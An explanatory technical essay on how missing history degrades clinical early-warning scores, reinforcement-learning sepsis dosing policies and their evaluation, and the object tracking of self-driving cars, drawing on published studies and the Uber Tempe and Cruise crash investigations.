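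Wong and colleagues also found that patients whose risk had fallen furthest were more likely to die than patients whose risk had fallen slightly. They attribute this to the fact that risk can only fall that far in patients who were very sick. A recovering patient may still be in more danger than a stable one, so a model needs both the level and the direction.

Observing a patient's present condition more closely may help more than any record of their past. In *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026) studied 4,581 patients for whom ward staff had called an emergency team. Eight signs a nurse can check without equipment, including cold skin, laboured breathing and how quickly colour returns to a pressed fingertip, predicted death within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.790, compared with about 0.70 for NEWS. Predicting death with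 NEWS was unusually hard in this group because 93% of the patients already scored 5 or more. Sebat and colleagues doubt that trends in vital signs can reliably reveal early deterioration, but they did not test any trends.

An overall AUC can also understate how much a trend helps with particular patients. Most patients who are about to deteriorate already have abnormal readings, and for them past readings add little. Past readings matter most for someone like patient A a few hours earlier, when a pressure of 114 still scored no points. If such patients are rare, the benefit will barely change the overall AUC, as in the earlier ward example.

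### Newer models

Recent systems use more of the record, and most do better than NEWS2, but few isolate the effect of history. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies that altered the score and named trends as one of three promising changes, along with age and the amount of oxygen a patient needs. One of the simplest alterations replaced the current score with the highest from the past 24 hours, which predicted death within a day better than the standard score.

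Joshi and colleagues built a model for a hospital in Wigan, starting with the current value of each measurement and, where useful, its minimum, maximum and change over 12 hours. They then removed the inputs that did not help. The inputs they kept included the highest and lowest blood pressures and the highest NEWS2 score. The only 12-hour change they kept was the change in NEWS2, perhaps because a total over several signs is less noisy than any one of them.

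In live use on 2,625 patients, the model's amber alerts caught 20% of deteriorations, and 45% of the alerts were correct. NEWS2 at a threshold of 9 caught 18%, but only 23% of its alerts were correct. The model also uses blood tests, age and frailty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from history.

Su, Chiu and colleagues (2022) provide a more direct comparison in *Improved inpatient deterioration detection in general wards by using time-series vital signs*. They trained a recurrent network to predict cardiac arrest from 8, 24 or 48 hours of vital signs, with one set of readings per eight hours. The AUC was 0.688 with 8 hours, 0.762 with 24 and 0.808 with 48. Part of that rise is due to a weak baseline, because a recurrent network is poorly suited to a single set of readings. The best simple model reached 0.729 with the same eight hours, and measured from there the gain is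 about 0.08 rather than 0.12. The data came from one hospital and included only 118 arrests.

The most relevant test of a language-model system is *Vital Trace* (Qu and Färber, 2026). Its system follows intensive care patients and predicts whether they will soon need drugs to support blood pressure, help with breathing or kidney support, or will deteriorate in general. It keeps a running memory of five scores, for the patient's circulation, breathing, kidneys, metabolism and inflammation, instead of rereading the whole record. At each step, one language model selects relevant rules from a hand-written list, predicts the risks, checks the predictions against the rules and updates the five scores.

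Qu and Färber removed one part at a time. The table shows the AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve (higher when a model catches more cases with fewer false alarms) and the calibration error (how far predicted risks are from actual frequencies, so lower is better).

| Version | AUC | Precision-recall area | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.834 | 0.502 | 0.089 |
| Without the patient memory | 0.759 | 0.394 | 0.233 |
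| Without rule selection | 0.767 | 0.333 | 0.238 |
| Without checking | 0.752 | 0.294 | 0.239 |
| Without the rules | 0.762 | 0.298 | 0.236 |

The system does clearly worse without the memory. But removing any one of the other parts hurts it about as much, so some of the drop may come from breaking up a system whose parts were designed to work together. Even without the memory, the system gets more than a snapshot, because its input at each step includes descriptions such as "rising lactate". The experiment therefore measures what a running memory adds to recent trends, and its estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.739 to 0.935 with the memory and from 0.526 to 0.760 without it.

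### Who gets measured

Patients with many readings are usually sicker than patients with few. British guidance allows 12 hours between measurements for a patient who scores 0 on NEWS2, while a patient who scores 7 or more should have continuous monitoring. Six readings might cover two and a half days for one patient and less than an hour for another. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns that models trained on such records can confuse the course of a disease with the behaviour of the staff. A model may learn that frequent measurement signals danger, which stops being true if the hospital changes its schedule or fits every patient with a wireless monitor.

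Leaving out patients with too few readings creates a different bias. Tanii and colleagues dropped 102 of their 161 emergencies because the records did not allow them to calculate a change. They also dropped 17,173 of about 20,000 comparison patients, mostly because of missing readings. Loisa and colleagues excluded 7,629 admissions that lasted less than three days, which also removed anyone who died or went to intensive care very early.

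Filling the gaps can make an unknown trend look flat. Joshi and colleagues carried the last reading forward until a new one arrived, so a patient whom nobody had measured for 12 hours would appear stable. Wong and colleagues set every trend to zero on the first day, when no earlier score existed, and the trend measures made that day's predictions slightly worse. A model could distinguish a flat trend from an unknown one if it also received the number of readings and the time since the last one.

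Treatment also affects the trends. Loisa and colleagues could not tell whether staff had acted on a rising score. If staff had acted and the patient recovered, the records would make a rising score look less dangerous than it is without treatment.

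## How treatment policies learned from hospital records go wrong without history

Doctors usually intervene when a patient gets worse, so hospital records mix the effects of an illness with the effects of its treatment. A program that learns treatment decisions from these records has to separate the two, which requires information about what the doctors were reacting to. If its state omits part of the patient's past that influenced the doctors' choices, its estimate of a treatment's effect can be wrong, and collecting more records of the same kind does not correct the error.

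Much of the research on this problem concerns sepsis. Doctors support the blood pressure of septic patients with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they still disagree about how much to give. Researchers have looked for better doses with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions lead to good outcomes over many steps. The best-known early attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018.

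### From hospital records to a dosing policy

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code. They used 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The method has five steps:

1. Cut each patient's record into four-hour bins, from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 52 hours after it. This gives at most 20 bins.
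2. Describe the patient in each bin with 47 variables, such as age, blood pressure, blood test results and fluid balance. Sort the descriptions into 750 clusters, and use the cluster as the state.
3. Sort the fluid given in each bin into five levels (none, or one of four quarters of the range of doses that doctors gave). Do the same for vasopressors, which makes 25 possible actions.
4. Give a reward of +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days later, and −100 otherwise.
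5. Count how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, and use these frequencies to find the action with the highest expected reward.

The last step solves this equation for every state $z$ and action $a$:

$$Q(z,a) = \sum_{z'} \hat P(z' \mid z,a)\,\bigl[\,r(z') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\,\bigr].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the observed frequency of moving from $z$ to $z'$ after action $a$, $r(z')$ is the reward for arriving in $z'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The policy picks the action with the largest $Q$. Since each value depends on the values of later states, an error in one state's value spreads to the decisions that lead to that state.

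The calculation relies on the Markov property, so it treats all patients in a cluster as interchangeable, however they got there. The AI Clinician's state includes fluid balance, which reflects some of a patient's history, but patients in the same cluster can still have quite different balances.

The learned policy depends heavily on the choice of clusters. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, policies from different random starting points agreed on only 26% of treatment choices. Doubling the number of clusters to 200 cut agreement with the original policy to 14%, compared with the 4% expected from picking among 25 actions at random. Every run used only current measurements, so none tested the effect of adding history.

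### How missing history makes a harmful dose look good

Suppose that 2,000 patients have the same current measurements. Half of them have had little fluid so far and half have had a lot. In this invented example, more fluid helps the first group and harms the second, and the doctors mostly know this:

| Fluid so far | Survival with more fluid | Survival without | Share whom doctors give more |
|---|---|---|---|
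| Little | 0.85 | 0.80 | 80% |
| A lot | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10% |

In the records, 730 of the 900 patients who got more fluid survived (81%), as did 700 of the 1,100 who did not get more (64%). A program given only the current measurements would estimate that more fluid raises survival by about 17 points. But giving more fluid to everyone instead of no one would lower survival by 2.5 points, because it would rise by 5 points in one group and fall by 10 in the other.

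The program is comparing two different mixtures of patients. Of those who got more fluid, 89% had received little before. Of those who did not, only 18% had. In symbols, the program estimates

$$P(\text{survive} \mid z,a) = \sum_h P(h \mid z,a)\,P(\text{survive} \mid h,a),$$

where $h$ is the patient's history. To find out what would happen if everyone in state $z$ received action $a$, it would have to weight the histories by $P(h \mid z)$, their shares among all patients in that state. The two weightings differ because the doctors' choices depended on $h$.

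A policy that trusts the 17-point benefit gives everyone more fluid:

| Policy | Survival |
|---|---|
| More fluid only for patients who have had little | 72.5% |
| What the doctors did | 71.5% |
| More fluid for no one | 70.0% |
| More fluid for everyone | 67.5% |

The program estimates that its policy will achieve 81% survival, but the policy does worse than the doctors it learned from. Half of its 5-point shortfall from the best policy comes from aliasing, because a snapshot policy must treat both groups alike and can reach at most 70% survival. The other half comes from misestimating the effect of giving more fluid. If the doctors had given more fluid to 45% of each group, regardless of earlier fluid, the records would have shown the true 2.5-point loss, and the program would have withheld the fluid.

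Earlier fluid is a **confounder** here, because it influenced both the doctors' decision and the outcome. Confounders can also make a treatment look worse than it is. The sickest patients get the most treatment and die most often, so a program that lacks information about how sick they are may attribute their deaths to the treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very severe organ failure. Almost no such patients had gone untreated, so the records contained little evidence against minimal treatment.

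Doctors' choices depend on more than the current measurements. In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) used records of 20,932 people to train models to predict which of the 25 doses doctors gave to septic patients. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.841 with only the current measurements, 0.911 with only the previous dose, and 0.947 with both. A recurrent network with the full history reached 0.957. Part of the gain is probably habit, since doctors often repeat a dose once a patient is stable. We also can't tell from these figures which parts of the history affect survival, as a confounder must.

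### Removing past doses from the state

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested what happens when a sepsis policy has no record of earlier treatment. They used data from the first 72 hours of intensive care for 7,956 patients, divided into one-hour intervals. The state included a recurrent network's summary of all measurements so far and the total fluid and vasopressor given up to the previous hour. A second network estimated the value of each of the 25 actions. The reward was the hourly decrease in the patient's predicted log-odds of dying within 30 days, so a fall in risk from 20% to 10% gave a reward of about 0.8.

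Lu and colleagues then retrained the policy without the dose totals and compared the two policies' recommendations for the test patients. The retrained policy recommended 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vasopressor and 1.7 to 3.1 times as much fluid. It recommended some vasopressor at every time point for every patient. When they replaced the recurrent network with another common type, the policy without totals recommended the maximum dose of both treatments most of the time.

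Lu and colleagues' explanation matches the invented example. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can damage the heart and circulation. Patients who have already had a lot of either treatment therefore benefit less from another dose, are less likely to get one, and have worse outcomes regardless. If the state omits past treatment, heavy treatment looks safer than it is. The omission would be harmless only if all the effects of past treatment on the future showed up in the measurements, which they consider implausible. Yet all three earlier sepsis studies that used this type of algorithm had left past treatment out.

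The policy without dose totals still had a summary of every earlier measurement, but this history of the patient's vital signs evidently did not make up for the missing record of treatment.

Lu and colleagues compared the policies' recommendations, not patient outcomes, so the experiment does not show how many patients either policy would save. They hypothesize that confounding caused the difference. Policies without the totals also varied a lot between training runs, so some of the difference may come from unstable training.

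Even with the totals included, the policy was not sensible. For patients with mild organ failure, it was still five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors. For the sickest patients, it rarely recommended the maximum doses that doctors commonly gave. Lu and colleagues suspect that the policy did not properly account for how ill the patients were. They also found that training from different random starting points produced policies with similar estimated values but quite different vasopressor doses, so the estimates gave no reason to prefer one policy over another.

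### A recovering patient and a missing clock

Ji and colleagues looked for similar problems in individual records. They picked cases where the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended far more treatment than doctors gave, and read the medical notes. One patient had just had heart bypass surgery. Doctors gave her fluid and vasopressors afterward, and by 20 hours into her stay they had mostly or completely stopped both. X-rays had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. She recovered well and went home five days after the operation.

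At 20 hours, her measurements were almost normal. The most common treatment for patients in her state was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. This would probably have put more fluid in her lungs. Ji and colleagues note that the model may have lacked important background, including her surgery.

Besides lacking history, the policy relied on very few examples. In the training data, doctors had chosen its action only six times in this state, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who received the common treatment, 148 survived. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is weak evidence that the policy's action is better. The method included this action because it ignored only those with fewer than five examples in a state.

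The state also did not record how much time had passed. The data stopped after 20 bins, and the method recorded every patient still in intensive care at that point as leaving for good, either to survive or to die within 90 days. Without the bin number, the model could not learn that these artificial endings happened only after the last bin. It spread them over the whole stay, so it predicted that patients in critical condition might leave after four hours. Including the bin number in the state would at least let a model tell early departures from the end of the data.

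### What happens inside a time bin

Averaging within a bin can erase history even when the state includes all earlier bins. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 55 mmHg for two hours, a doctor then starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 for the next two hours. The average for the four-hour bin is 65. Because that average includes the drug's effect, the program learns that the doctor gave the drug at a pressure of 65, when the doctor was reacting to 55.

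Lu and colleagues avoided this by moving any measurement taken after a treatment into the next bin. They also compared one-hour with four-hour bins. With their main recurrent network, four-hour bins made the policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often. With the other type of network, four-hour bins increased the policy's use of fluid by 20% and more than doubled its use of the maximum fluid dose. Nothing about sepsis explains why the effect of bin length would depend on the type of network.

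Shorter bins put the state closer to the moment of decision and would be better with unlimited data. But they also give the program more decisions to learn, which can make its policy less stable when data is limited.

Long bins may explain another odd result in the rebuilt AI Clinician. Doctors normally take patients off vasopressors before discharging them from intensive care. Only 4.9% of training records that ended with a surviving patient's discharge had a vasopressor in the last bin, compared with 52.8% of simulated stays under the learned policy. The method labels each bin with its highest vasopressor dose, so a patient who stopped the drug early in the last bin looks the same as one who left while still on it. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model therefore came to treat discharge on vasopressors as a good outcome.

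### Summaries that a network learns

Many researchers, including Li and colleagues, use a recurrent network's memory as the state instead of choosing by hand what to keep. In *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained seven networks to predict the next observations of 19,418 septic patients. Six carried a memory from one bin to the next, while the seventh, an autoencoder, summarised each bin separately. They then trained a policy on each kind of state and estimated its value from the records.

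| Network | Carries memory | Error in predicting the next observation | Estimated value of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled dynamics module | Yes | 0.465 | Below the autoencoder's |
| Basic recurrent network | Yes | 0.466 | Above the autoencoder's |
| Approximate information state | Yes | 0.468 | Above the autoencoder's |
| ODE-RNN | Yes | 0.470 | Below the autoencoder's |
| Autoencoder | No | 0.480 | (baseline) |
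| Neural controlled differential equation | Yes | 0.489 | Highest of all |
| Deep signature transform | Yes | 0.586 | Below the autoencoder's |

Memory reduced the prediction error by at most 3%. Compared with the network without memory, the most accurate network produced a worse policy, and the network that produced the best policy predicted less accurately. How well a state predicts the next observation is therefore a poor guide to how well it supports treatment decisions.

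One possible reason is that a network trained this way keeps only what helps it predict the next few hours. The total fluid a patient has received may barely change the next readings but still matter for organ damage days later. Lu and colleagues point out that nobody trains these networks to keep the information a policy needs, such as what influenced the doctors' choices and what changes a treatment's effect. Killian and colleagues leave open whether their states distinguish patients who are improving from those who are getting worse.

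Learned summaries can also fail during training. In *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao (2025) re-examined the neural controlled differential equation, a network that had produced the best policy in 2020. It treats a patient's record as a continuous curve, which suits irregular measurements. Gao found that training the network too long made it unstable, and the policy's estimated value fell from above 0.9 to about 0, on a scale where death scores −1 and survival 1.

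A learned summary of the patient's history can also be used to flag treatments to avoid, a more modest goal than choosing the best dose. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) does this with a recurrent state that covers all observations so far and the last treatment. Further networks estimate how likely each treatment is to lead to a dead end, a condition from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. If that chance is at least 80%, a policy should choose the treatment at most 20% of the time. In the test data, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with false alarms for 0.6% of survivors.

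This approach requires less from the data than finding the best treatment, but confounding can still bias its results. Doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply in the hours before a patient's first warning. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have contributed to the patient's decline, but doctors may also have raised the doses because the patient was already declining.

### What recent studies put in the state

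Newer studies usually give the policy some history. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trained policies on the same 18,377 intensive care stays using time bins of one, two, four and eight hours, each time with a recurrent network that summarised all earlier observations and treatments. Of the 13 previous sepsis studies they list, ten had used only four-hour bins.

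When training used a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour, policies learned from one-hour and two-hour bins were the most stable and did best overall, but the differences were small. On one-hour test data, the estimated survival rates were 95.8% for one-hour bins, 96.3% for two-hour bins, 97.6% for four-hour bins and 93.3% for eight-hour bins, compared with 94.1% under the doctors. The four policies' uncertainty intervals overlap, and the 97.6% estimate is based on about half as much usable data as the others. On four-hour test data, all four policies scored between 94.4% and 94.9%. Every policy had a recurrent state, so the experiment measures the effect of bin length and not the value of history.

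Other recent designs vary widely:

- Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, use a state that a doctor could read, made of the current measurements, the last treatment and simple summaries of what came before.
- Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, represent each patient as a network of linked data that changes over time, and train the state to predict what the patient will look like next.
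- *ClinSDT* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which chooses each dose from the patient's history up to that point.

A policy that accepts history can still receive an unrealistic one during testing. In *ClinSDT*'s simulated treatment, the history consists of the policy's own earlier doses and a model's predictions of how the patient responded. If those predictions drift from how a real patient would respond, the policy bases later decisions on an inaccurate history. The policy also receives a target for the patient's total improvement, which the researchers take from the real patient's outcome and which a doctor would not know during treatment.

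### Judging a policy from old records

Researchers cannot simply try an unproven policy on patients, so they estimate its value from patients whom doctors have already treated. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. The weight of patient $n$ is

$$w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid z_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid z_t)},$$

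where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action and $\mu$ is the estimated probability that a doctor would. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

These weights depend on the state, so an evaluation can repeat the mistake made in learning. In the example with 2,000 patients, every patient who got more fluid has the same weight when the state is only a snapshot. The estimated survival rate if everyone gets more fluid is then 81%, the same wrong figure the program learned. If the state includes earlier fluid, the weights are 1.25 for patients who had received little and 10 for those who had received a lot, and the estimate is the correct 67.5%.

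The correct estimate is also less certain, because half the total weight now falls on 100 patients. The effective sample size, $(\sum_n w_n)^2 / \sum_n w_n^2$, is a standard measure of this. It is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate, and it falls from 900 to about 356 when the state includes earlier fluid.

History can also make estimates more precise. In rheumatoid arthritis records, Matsson and colleagues (2024) found that a fuller history made doctors' choices more predictable, so the inverse probabilities of those choices grew more slowly over successive visits. These inverse probabilities are the weights used to evaluate a policy that agrees with the doctors.

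A sepsis record typically has about 13 decisions, one every four hours, and the weights multiply at each one. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. Those patients were not typical, because their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13. One version of the method rated a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above all the others. Only patients whom doctors had left untreated, mostly because they were less ill, counted towards that estimate.

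A simpler check is to plot death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Death rates are usually lowest where the gap is zero, but that doesn't show the policy is good. Gottesman and colleagues got much the same curve for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment, because most doses are small and the patients who received large ones were already sicker.

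The problem persists in a 2025 study by Matsson and colleagues. They evaluated four reinforcement learning policies for sepsis on 2,297 test patients, and the effective sample sizes ranged from 1.7 to 19.3. A policy that chose doses at random received the highest estimated value, 97.9 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 71.6 for the doctors, but its effective sample size was 1.6. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for similar patients scored 74.1 with an effective sample size of 64. Researchers can judge this policy more reliably, but it can improve on current practice only modestly.

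All of these studies tested their policies on records or in simulation, not on patients, although other groups may have run trials. Sun and Tang call for stronger clinical validation and warn that the doses their policies recommend differ substantially from those doctors gave. Lu and colleagues propose that, before any trial, researchers train policies under many reasonable settings, keep the recommendations on which the policies agree, and ask medical experts to check them.

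## Self-driving cars that lose track of how objects have moved

A driverless car has to predict where everyone nearby will be in the next few seconds, which depends on how they have been moving. A single camera image or laser scan gives only their positions. Radar also measures speed, but only towards or away from the car, so it reveals little about a pedestrian walking across the road. The car's software therefore has to link detections of the same object from different moments. If it loses that link, it can't work out how the object has moved, however good the sensors are.

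### From detections to a track

A track is the software's record of one object over time. A typical system builds its tracks by repeating four steps many times a second:

1. Detect the objects in the latest sensor data and classify each one, for example as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle.
2. Move each existing track forward to where its object should be by now, and match it to a nearby detection. A detection with no match starts a new track, and the system deletes any track that goes too long without a match.
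3. Estimate the object's velocity from the matched positions.
4. Predict its path from that velocity and, often, from what objects of its class usually do, such as following their lane.

If the object keeps a constant velocity $v$, its predicted position $\tau$ seconds after time $t$ is

$$\hat p(t+\tau) = p(t) + v\,\tau.$$

*DQ3D* (2025), a camera-based detector, for example, stores a position, a velocity, a learned description, the time elapsed and the camera's pose for each object in several recent frames. Before it compares a stored object with the new image, it corrects for the car's movement and then for the object's. Without the first correction, a parked van would seem to slide backwards as the car drove past.

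Matching can fail in two ways. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a track sometimes jumped from one object to another, and the jump appeared in the estimated velocity. But narrowing the radius used to estimate velocity gave moving objects a velocity of zero.

A restarted track can have an accurate position, but it has no velocity until a second detection arrives. Deleting a track loses more, because the software then has no record of the object until it detects the object again.

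### A pedestrian crossing at walking pace

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). A pedestrian is crossing from the left at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, and will reach the centre of the car's path at a point 80 metres ahead. In the last three readings, taken half a second apart, she was 7.0, 6.3 and 5.6 metres from the centre.

With all three positions, the software estimates her sideways velocity as (5.6 − 7.0) / 1.0 = −1.4 metres per second. With only the last one, it has to guess, and a common guess is that she is standing still:

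| Seconds from now | Predicted distance, three positions (m) | Predicted distance, one position (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

The car covers the 80 metres in four seconds, so it would collide under the first prediction and miss comfortably under the second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 29 metres to stop, so it has more than two seconds to react to the first prediction.

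If the software keeps assuming that she is standing still, it predicts no collision until she steps into the car's path. If that path is 2 metres wide, she enters it 0.7 seconds before the car arrives, when the car is 14 metres away. Even if the car brakes at once, it hits her at about 14 metres per second (32 mph).

The velocity estimate is still poor when the second reading after a restart arrives. If each position has a typical error of 0.2 metres, two readings a tenth of a second apart give a velocity with an error of 2.8 metres per second, twice her walking speed, compared with about 0.3 for the three readings above. Software that restarts the track every few tenths of a second would hardly ever have a usable estimate of her motion.

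### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had done. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 metres away, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. It went on detecting her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian:

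| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
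| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also assigned likely goals by class, predicting that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

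These rules explain most of the table. After the software changed her classification, it had no motion history to work with and usually predicted that she would stay still. When a classification lasted a few tenths of a second, the software had a short history, but it combined this with the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. It never predicted that she would walk across the road.

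At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan would have worked only if she had stopped. The maneuver was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

Besides the discarded history, the NTSB gave two reasons for the wrong predictions. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough, since the software could still have expected a "bicycle" to turn along the lane. But several seconds of steady sideways movement would have been strong evidence against such a turn.

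Uber later changed the software to use all of an object's previous positions even when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. The simulation doesn't show how much the retained history helped, because several things had changed at once and software that classifies someone correctly from the start doesn't have to recover from a reclassification.

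### The other causes in Tempe

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking to avoid violent braking after false alarms. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. The car would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown.

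Under Uber's braking limits, the car could not have avoided hitting her even without the delay, but it could have hit her more slowly. Braking could build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the permitted maximum of 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash.

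A human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking as late as about two seconds before impact.

The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing causes were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against their inattention, all of which the board attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

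The board did not include the tracking rule in that list, and treated it as one of several limitations that developers should expect in an experimental system and protect against. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks. Yet Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

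### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent in a filing to California regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used it to assemble this timeline:

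| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The taxi loses its track of her, and detects her only intermittently from then on |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
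| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |

While the taxi still had accurate tracks of both the pedestrian and the Nissan, its software checked whether either would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. So losing the track was not the main reason for the first impact.

Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough, and the Nissan hit her about two seconds before that point. Koopman argues that the taxi had time to stop. To do so, it would have had to brake while she was still in the other lane or at the instant she landed.

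Exponent traced the taxi's later movement to a chain of errors. Just before impact, the taxi's own body blocked its laser sensors' view of all but the pedestrian's raised leg. The resulting track put her in the wrong place, so the collision system registered an impact to the taxi's side and triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where that manoeuvre should have ended, but it drove on because a map error marked the spot as unsuitable.

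Losing track of the pedestrian's position helps explain why the taxi chose the wrong manoeuvre, but without the map error it would presumably have stayed where it was. Exponent found that the intermittent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the later movement, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person.

A longer history of the pedestrian's positions would probably not have located her, because she had tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and her earlier walking speed was no guide to where she landed. It might have been enough to remember just that another car had hit a person nearby moments earlier and that the taxi had then lost track of her. Koopman argues that the taxi should not have moved in that situation without approval from remote staff.

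Better use of current sensor data would also have helped. One of the taxi's side cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi's final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because their software could try to pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

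### Road users out of sight

Even when nothing goes wrong, vehicles and pedestrians constantly disappear behind other objects. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. At any moment, about 30% of the road users in these drives returned no laser or radar signal, because something blocked the view or they were out of range.

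Most driving models drop road users who are hidden from view, partly because researchers usually remove them from the correct answers used to train and score the models. A model that remembers a pedestrian behind a van is then penalized for a false alarm. Papais and colleagues filled in the missing positions, mostly by interpolating between the points where a road user disappeared and reappeared.

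They then modified an existing model, SparseDrive. The new model, BeyondSight, first moves every remembered road user forward without consulting the current images. It separately updates its estimates from the images, and for each road user keeps whichever version it is more confident in. The table shows its accuracy on hidden road users, measured by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Each row adds a part to the one above:

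| Model | Trained on standard labels | Trained with hidden road users labelled |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| With memory moved forward | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| With memory and images combined | 0.000 | 0.194 |

Adding memory to the model didn't help until training rewarded the model for using it. The new labels alone also helped little. With further additions, the complete model reached 0.249 for hidden road users, still well below its 0.421 for visible ones.

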